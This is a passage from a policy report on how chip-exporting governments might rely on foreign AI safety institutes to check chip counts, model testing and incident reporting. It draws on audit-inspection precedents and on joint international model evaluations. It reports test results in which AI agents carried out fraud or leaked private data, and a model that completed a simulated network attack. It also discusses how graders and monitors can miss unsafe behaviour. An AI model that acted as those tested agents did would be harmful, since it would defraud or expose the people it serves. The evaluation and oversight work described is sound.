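Congress changed the incentives in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company if a foreign government kept the board from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the board formally found that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections (PCAOB, 2021).

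The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. The board's chair said inspectors would have access to any firm they chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions", according to Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*, but China's securities regulator said that American inspectors would receive documents through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in interviews. That autumn the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine the work of two firms. In December it announced that it had obtained complete access and credited the new law, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Getting that access took more than 15 years and an act of Congress, according to *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China and Hong Kong* (2022). Congress then shortened the deadline from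 three years to two.

In the first reports from these inspections, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its announcement list, *All International Updates*. In a statement on its 2026 budget, the board said its inspectors had covered every Chinese and Hong Kong firm then auditing companies listed in the United States.

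Access hasn't settled the dispute for good. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that the board's new leaders would look again at whether it had "robust access" to auditors working for Chinese companies. The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited Hong Kong and mainland China in October. PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* shows no new finding against China between then and 19 November.

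The board's willingness to penalise firms has also varied. According to the consultancy Cornerstone Research, it completed 28 cases over faulty audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. A foreign government that expected American inspectors to lose interest might wait.

For a chip exporter, the most useful part of this case is the automatic penalty. Once the board had made its finding and the required years had passed, the SEC had to ban trading, so China couldn't hope to avoid the ban by bargaining with the White House. A chip licence could likewise stop shipments if, for a fixed period, the host prevented the exporter from checking the work of the host's institute. The period would have to be months, because two years is enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the hypothetical data centre.

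### When an exporter could trust a foreign institute

The FDA and the FAA already had written standards when they began assessing foreign regulators. Governments could write a standard for condition (a) fairly quickly. It might specify how many chips to select, how to select them, and what calculation to run on each.

Condition (b) would need a much longer document, specifying which dangers to test for, how hard testers must try to get round a model's refusals, and how to prove that the version tested was the version released. Without agreement on these points, BIS couldn't tell an institute with low standards from one that honestly disagreed with it. Condition (c) needs a definition of a serious incident and a rule on when the 15 days begin.

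The exporter would also want evidence that the institute acts against companies in its own country. The best evidence would be a record of failed tests, delayed releases or penalties, which a young institute won't have. Even a good record may consist of cases against small companies, and the 737 MAX case suggests that an authority can be strict with small companies but too trusting of a national champion. If the country has only one large AI company, there may be no relevant cases until something goes wrong.

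In the meantime, BIS could send experts to watch the institute at work, as the FDA did with European auditors, and to repeat some of its reviews. Suppose the institute approves all six of the recipient's model tests in a year, but two of them are worthless. If the experts repeat one review chosen at random, they have a 33% chance of finding a worthless test. With two reviews the chance is 60%, and with three it is 80%. These figures assume the experts always recognise a worthless test, which is optimistic. BIS could start with three reviews a year, drop to one after a few good years, and return to three if it found that the institute had approved a worthless test. The host would have to agree in advance to let the experts examine the model.

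A right to withdraw has little value if using it would hurt the exporter too much. The FAA can freeze new routes from Thailand with little harm to the United States. If BIS stopped all chip shipments to the UAE, American chipmakers and the American cloud companies operating there would also suffer, and they would complain to the White House. Smaller penalties, such as more frequent rechecks or a delay to one shipment, are easier to carry out and therefore more likely to influence the host.

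### Certifying countries instead of companies

An exporter that assessed every recipient country alone would have a lot of work, and other exporters might disagree with its results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving the job to a new International AI Organization. The organization would set minimum safety standards and certify whole countries, while each country's own regulators would oversee its companies.

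Participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to that country. A country would need a certificate to receive chips, but the certificate might not be enough, so the United States could still turn down a buyer it thought likely to divert them.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which a country would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train models on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Data centres would have to report when customers trained advanced models. The hypothetical data centre would need a licence. It could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, or about 630 such runs a year at full capacity, which is a lot for any regulator to review. Trager and colleagues do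 say that the threshold would have to change over time.

The organisation's own staff would assess the countries. Its governing body could elect these assessors for limited terms, with quotas for each region. They would check whether a country had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. That would be a large improvement on the Sanders bill, which would judge only a country's laws.

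The model for this assessment is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It scores countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. It put the UAE on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had stepped up investigations and penalties. An international body can therefore criticise a rich partner of the United States and get it to strengthen enforcement. But FATF's last full round of evaluations took about a decade, whereas a judgement on an AI regulator could be out of date within a year.

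The proposal addresses worries about sovereignty well. National regulators would examine the companies, so foreign assessors wouldn't need to see a leading company's models or methods. Trager and colleagues describe the regulators as a "firewall" against leaks. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly, which would suit a country such as Malaysia if it has data centres but few people who can test models.

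But the same firewall would weaken the assessment. FDA staff could judge European inspectorates because they could watch them being examined and read their reports. To judge whether a regulator had reviewed a model test properly, an assessor would need to see the test results and perhaps query the model, which the firewall is meant to prevent. Without that access, the assessor could count the regulator's staff and read its laws, but would miss a failure like the FAA's with Boeing. Letting assessors repeat a few reviews on the regulator's premises, without taking any material away, might be a tolerable compromise.

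Timing is another problem. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of an International AI Organization within six months of a global summit. The United States and the EU needed 21 years to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, even though they shared a purpose and both had long experience. Neither the organisation nor an agreed standard for it to apply exists yet.

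Certification could also collapse if an important member left. One version of the proposal would require countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before being certified, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on a new political decision each time. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few large markets left, others could follow in turn. One of those large markets would probably be the United States, which has already dropped both the AI Diffusion Rule and its draft rule of 2026.

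A small group of allies could start sooner. Trager and colleagues think such a group would share secrets more readily, though countries outside it would be less likely to accept its standards. They also suggest that individual governments could run their own assessments, as the FAA does, but warn that this might make the international certificate less valuable. For the United States, BIS could handle chip counting, but assessors for model tests would have to come from CAISI or a friendly country's institute.

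## The capacity of AI safety institutes to monitor their own countries

Several of the countries buying large numbers of AI chips may not have an AI safety institute for an exporting government to rely on. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the main international group: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government coordinates it.

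The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first guide to good practice for outside organisations that test AI. It covers choosing tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out everything a model can do, and keeping records. A shared method would help BIS understand a foreign institute's results. But the guide doesn't cover which results should stop a model's release, and membership of the network doesn't certify that an institute is competent.

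### Institutes in the countries that buy chips

Of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Singapore and Brazil, only Singapore belongs to the network. In January 2025, India announced its own institute, which draws on universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI programme.

The other four countries all have officials who work on AI, but there is no clear sign so far that any has a government body dedicated to testing advanced models. Malaysia opened a National AI Office in 2024, mainly to coordinate policy and speed up adoption. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has written AI rules and also built AI models. In the UAE, the chairman of G42 also chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would give the data-protection authority the leading role in AI regulation.

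A country can start without a large institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for one of the network's joint tests. Malaysia or Brazil could similarly borrow researchers from universities, but those researchers would have no special right to enter a data centre.

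### Money, staff and legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded body of its kind, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*, which puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart CAISI's at $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

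| Body | Resources | Power to demand a model | Links to the promotion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None of its own; developers agree to give access | Part of the science and technology department, which also promotes AI |
| CAISI (US) | About $10 million a year | None of its own; developers agree to give access | Part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports |
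| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom don't test models | Can demand documents and access, and fine developers | Part of the European Commission, which also funds AI development |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Based at a university centre that the government set up with S$50 million | None of its own | Works closely with the agency that develops the digital industry |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Relies heavily on partner universities and research bodies | None of its own | Part of a programme that also pays for chips and Indian models |

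Four of the five institutes test models by agreement with developers and can't punish a developer that refuses. The fifth, the EU AI Office, has been able since August 2026 to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers cover models sold in the EU, so a European data centre that trained a model only for customers elsewhere might not be covered.

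The British government has so far left testing voluntary. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, saw it leaning against making testing mandatory. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If the institute became an inspector, companies might show it less than they do now.

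When an institute can't stop a release, another part of its government sometimes can. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and two White House offices reportedly made the decision. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve customers one by one in the meantime. A recipient country could similarly have its institute test models and a ministry give the orders, but BIS would then have to assess the ministry as well.

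### Three joint tests

Members of the network have published three exercises in which they tested the same models together. These are the best evidence on whether one institute could rely on another's results.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The three teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After they fixed these differences, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

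Scores differed more on a reading test, and nobody needed to correct the differences. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 82.7 in the American one, because the Americans had told it to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous skill and a licence had banned the release of any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have blocked the model's release.

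BIS therefore couldn't treat a gap of five or even nine points as a sign that an institute had lied. It would need to agree on the settings with the institute beforehand and see the records afterwards.

For the second exercise, published in February 2025, members translated about 6,000 prompts to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Telugu. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then reviewed its grades. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader in several languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that the disagreement was greatest in Japanese and Telugu. The members also agreed on the set-up of the hacking tests in advance, which saved them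 time reconciling results later.

The third exercise was the largest and tested AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part, but not the US. In one half, the participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%.

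Two other models graded the same records as the human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models classed the request as harmless. An institute that relied only on a model for grading to save money would probably approve some tests it shouldn't.

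The Canadian team noticed that the smaller model looked safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving private information. The team concluded that the model was just worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An institute that looked only at the score might report that a recipient's model was safe when it was only bad at following instructions in the language tested.

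The human scores weren't perfectly consistent either. For the larger model in English, the Canadian chapter gives a pass rate of 57% and the French chapter 60%, perhaps because the teams treated unclear cases differently.

In the other half of the exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two more models on hacking puzzles. Some puzzles were faulty. One set of instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test computers appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models could have worked around many of these faults, but Seah and colleagues accept that the scores may be too low.

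The three exercises show that institutes can reach similar results when they share code, settings and records. They are much weaker evidence that institutes could police compliance. No billion-dollar chip shipment depended on the results, no developer was trying to pass off a safer model as the real one, and the institutes wanted their methods to agree.

### What the strongest institute can do

The UK institute tests the most powerful models before their release. In 2024, it and the American institute jointly ran such tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each developer gave the institutes access for a limited period, and the institutes shared their findings with the developer before publishing them.

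Its work has since become more ambitious. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The result depended on the institute having the model itself, tools for it to use, and enough computing power for repeated long attempts.

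A recipient's institute wouldn't have to develop all its testing tools and methods itself. The UK institute gives away testing software and published an engineering guide in 2026, and Singapore also offers free testing tools. Smaller institutes could follow the advice of France's institute to decide first which results would change a decision, then start with quick tests and run more thorough ones only if those find something. They would still need staff who can tell when a test has gone wrong.

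### Testing a model at the invented data centre

To monitor condition (b), an institute would need the test records, access to the model and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. It would also need notice before a large training run finished, and permission to question the model with and without its safety filters. The recipient would have to supply a digital fingerprint of the finished model (a short code calculated from the model's file).

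The fingerprint helps show that the released model is the one tested, because changing the model file changes the fingerprint. If customers can download the model, the institute can calculate the fingerprint from a downloaded copy. If customers can use the model only through a website, an inspector would have to calculate the fingerprint on the recipient's servers and return unannounced to check that nobody had switched the model.

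Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle. Suppose the institute gives the model the 119 hacking puzzles from the third exercise, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most about 3 billion tokens, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 500 billion parameters. One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take about 11 days, and ten servers would take about a day. (Generating text is usually less efficient than training, so it might take several times longer.)

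Repeated attempts are worthwhile because a single attempt can miss an ability. One of the two models solved 57% of the puzzles in the easier set in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a recipient's model can carry out a dangerous task one time in five. A recipient that tested it once would have an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and could truthfully record the failure. With ten attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 11%.

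Human review would take longer than the automated work. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each record, the 156 tasks of the third exercise would take 26 hours for one model in one language. Six models a year in three languages would take one person about 12 working weeks. Even a small institute could manage that, and a local institute might do it better than BIS or an American auditor. The automatic graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so India's institute could catch mistakes in the first two, which few American testers speak.

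Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would be harder to staff. The questions and correct answers may be dangerous, and Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods openly but keep that material secret. BIS might therefore have to either accept an institute's conclusion on the most important danger without seeing all the evidence, or send someone with a security clearance to read it at the institute.

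### Investigating a late incident report

For condition (c), an institute could help decide whether an incident was serious enough for the 15-day limit to apply. If the recipient had kept the logs and the exact version of the model, the institute might be able to reproduce what the model did. If an engineer saw the logs weeks before a manager called the incident serious, the institute could judge whether the logs were alarming enough to start the 15-day period when the engineer saw them.

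Finding out who read those logs requires an investigator. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the British government's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This money is separate from the institute's £120 million, which suggests that even the UK doesn't expect its institute to investigate incidents alone.

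Unlike any foreign monitor, a host government can have its police seize computers and its courts order local employees to testify, but only under local law. Condition (c) is a term of an American licence, and breaking it may not be an offence in the recipient's country. If the host wants its institute to monitor the condition, it would be wise to copy the 15-day rule into its own law, with a penalty for destroying records. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

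### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has no known institute for testing advanced models, but it is building up its oversight of data centres. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require them to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were already operating.

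Malaysia's government knows little about who uses the country's data centres. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips that leave the country. But it doesn't license imports, and data centres don't have to name their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. In late November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers based in China, according to The Straits Times, and the digital ministry expected to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

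The law would be most useful for condition (a), because BIS lacks an up-to-date count of the chips at each site. If the invented data centre were in Malaysia and had declared 50,000 imported chips, and permits showed that 300 had gone abroad for repair, an inspector should find 49,700. But an official who saw only the totals wouldn't know which chips to look for, and the minister didn't say whether operators would have to declare serial numbers or admit inspectors.

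Electricity figures would reveal only large discrepancies. If the recipient had sold 500 of its chips, the site's maximum draw of about 64 megawatts would fall by only about 0.6 megawatts, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary change in workload. The drop would be noticeable if it had sold half of them. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity that they reserve but don't use, which would make a mostly empty data centre expensive to maintain.

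The plan does almost nothing yet for conditions (b) and (c). The bill is still a draft, so the government could add a duty to report large training runs and serious incidents, but it would then need someone who can understand the reports.

Johari has already suggested something like recognition for condition (a), saying that if the American authorities want confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". That offer is more useful if Malaysia checks the operators' declarations itself. The trade ministry says it makes "verification visits" to data centres as part of regular monitoring, but that a visit doesn't clear a company of wrongdoing.

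Local records can also correct American mistakes. On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, listing three of them under Malaysia. One of the three, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary. The Malaysian ministry replied that it wasn't a Malaysian company or a tenant of any Malaysian data centre, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

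An exporting government that wants a foreign institute to find breaches should also share its suspicions with the institute, unless doing so would warn the recipient. Singapore's authorities complained in November that they had received little help from the US when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

### Reporting on the government's own favourites

A recipient's institute may share its government's wish to keep receiving chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, whose main job is to attract investment, told data centres to shut out the seven blacklisted companies. It acted quickly, but BIS had already named the companies. An institute monitoring a safety condition would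 have to be the first to report a company that its government wanted to succeed.

The conflict is worse where the state owns the recipient. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's de facto ruler, chairs the country's state-owned AI company, Humain, so reporting Humain would be at least as hard for a Saudi institute as reporting G42 would be for an Emirati one.

Better-established institutes are also close to their governments. Jade Leung became vice-chair of the UK institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce at the same time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the US, the standards agency that houses CAISI has renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium and widened the consortium's work to include encouraging the use of American AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites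 New Members* (2026) reports. A foreign government that BIS asked to make its institute more independent could reasonably point to these facts, though neither shows that an institute has changed a test result to please its government.

An institute's bias may also depend on the recipient. It might be lenient with a national champion but strict with a foreign tenant that competes with one. BIS would then have more reason to doubt a good report on the champion and a bad report on the tenant.

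Self-interest can also encourage a host country to be honest. A country that wants next year's chips has a reason to protect its reputation, especially if one recipient's breach could delay shipments to all the others. The other recipients would then have a reason to want a strict institute. These incentives are less effective if the recipient that broke the rules also has the most influence over the government, as could easily happen in the Gulf.

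Of the four possible monitors, a local institute intrudes least on the recipient country's sovereignty, but it exposes the exporter to more risk. If the institute wrongly approves a test, BIS may not find out until the recipient has its chips and the model is in use.

BIS could reduce that risk by asking for protections before it relied on an institute. The host government could appoint the director for a fixed term and forbid ministers to change a finding. The institute could send each finding to BIS and its own government at the same time, so that nobody could soften it first. It could also publish how many models it had reviewed and how many tests it had rejected. If an institute completed dozens of reviews over several years without a rejection, BIS would have good reason to send its own experts to repeat some of those reviews.
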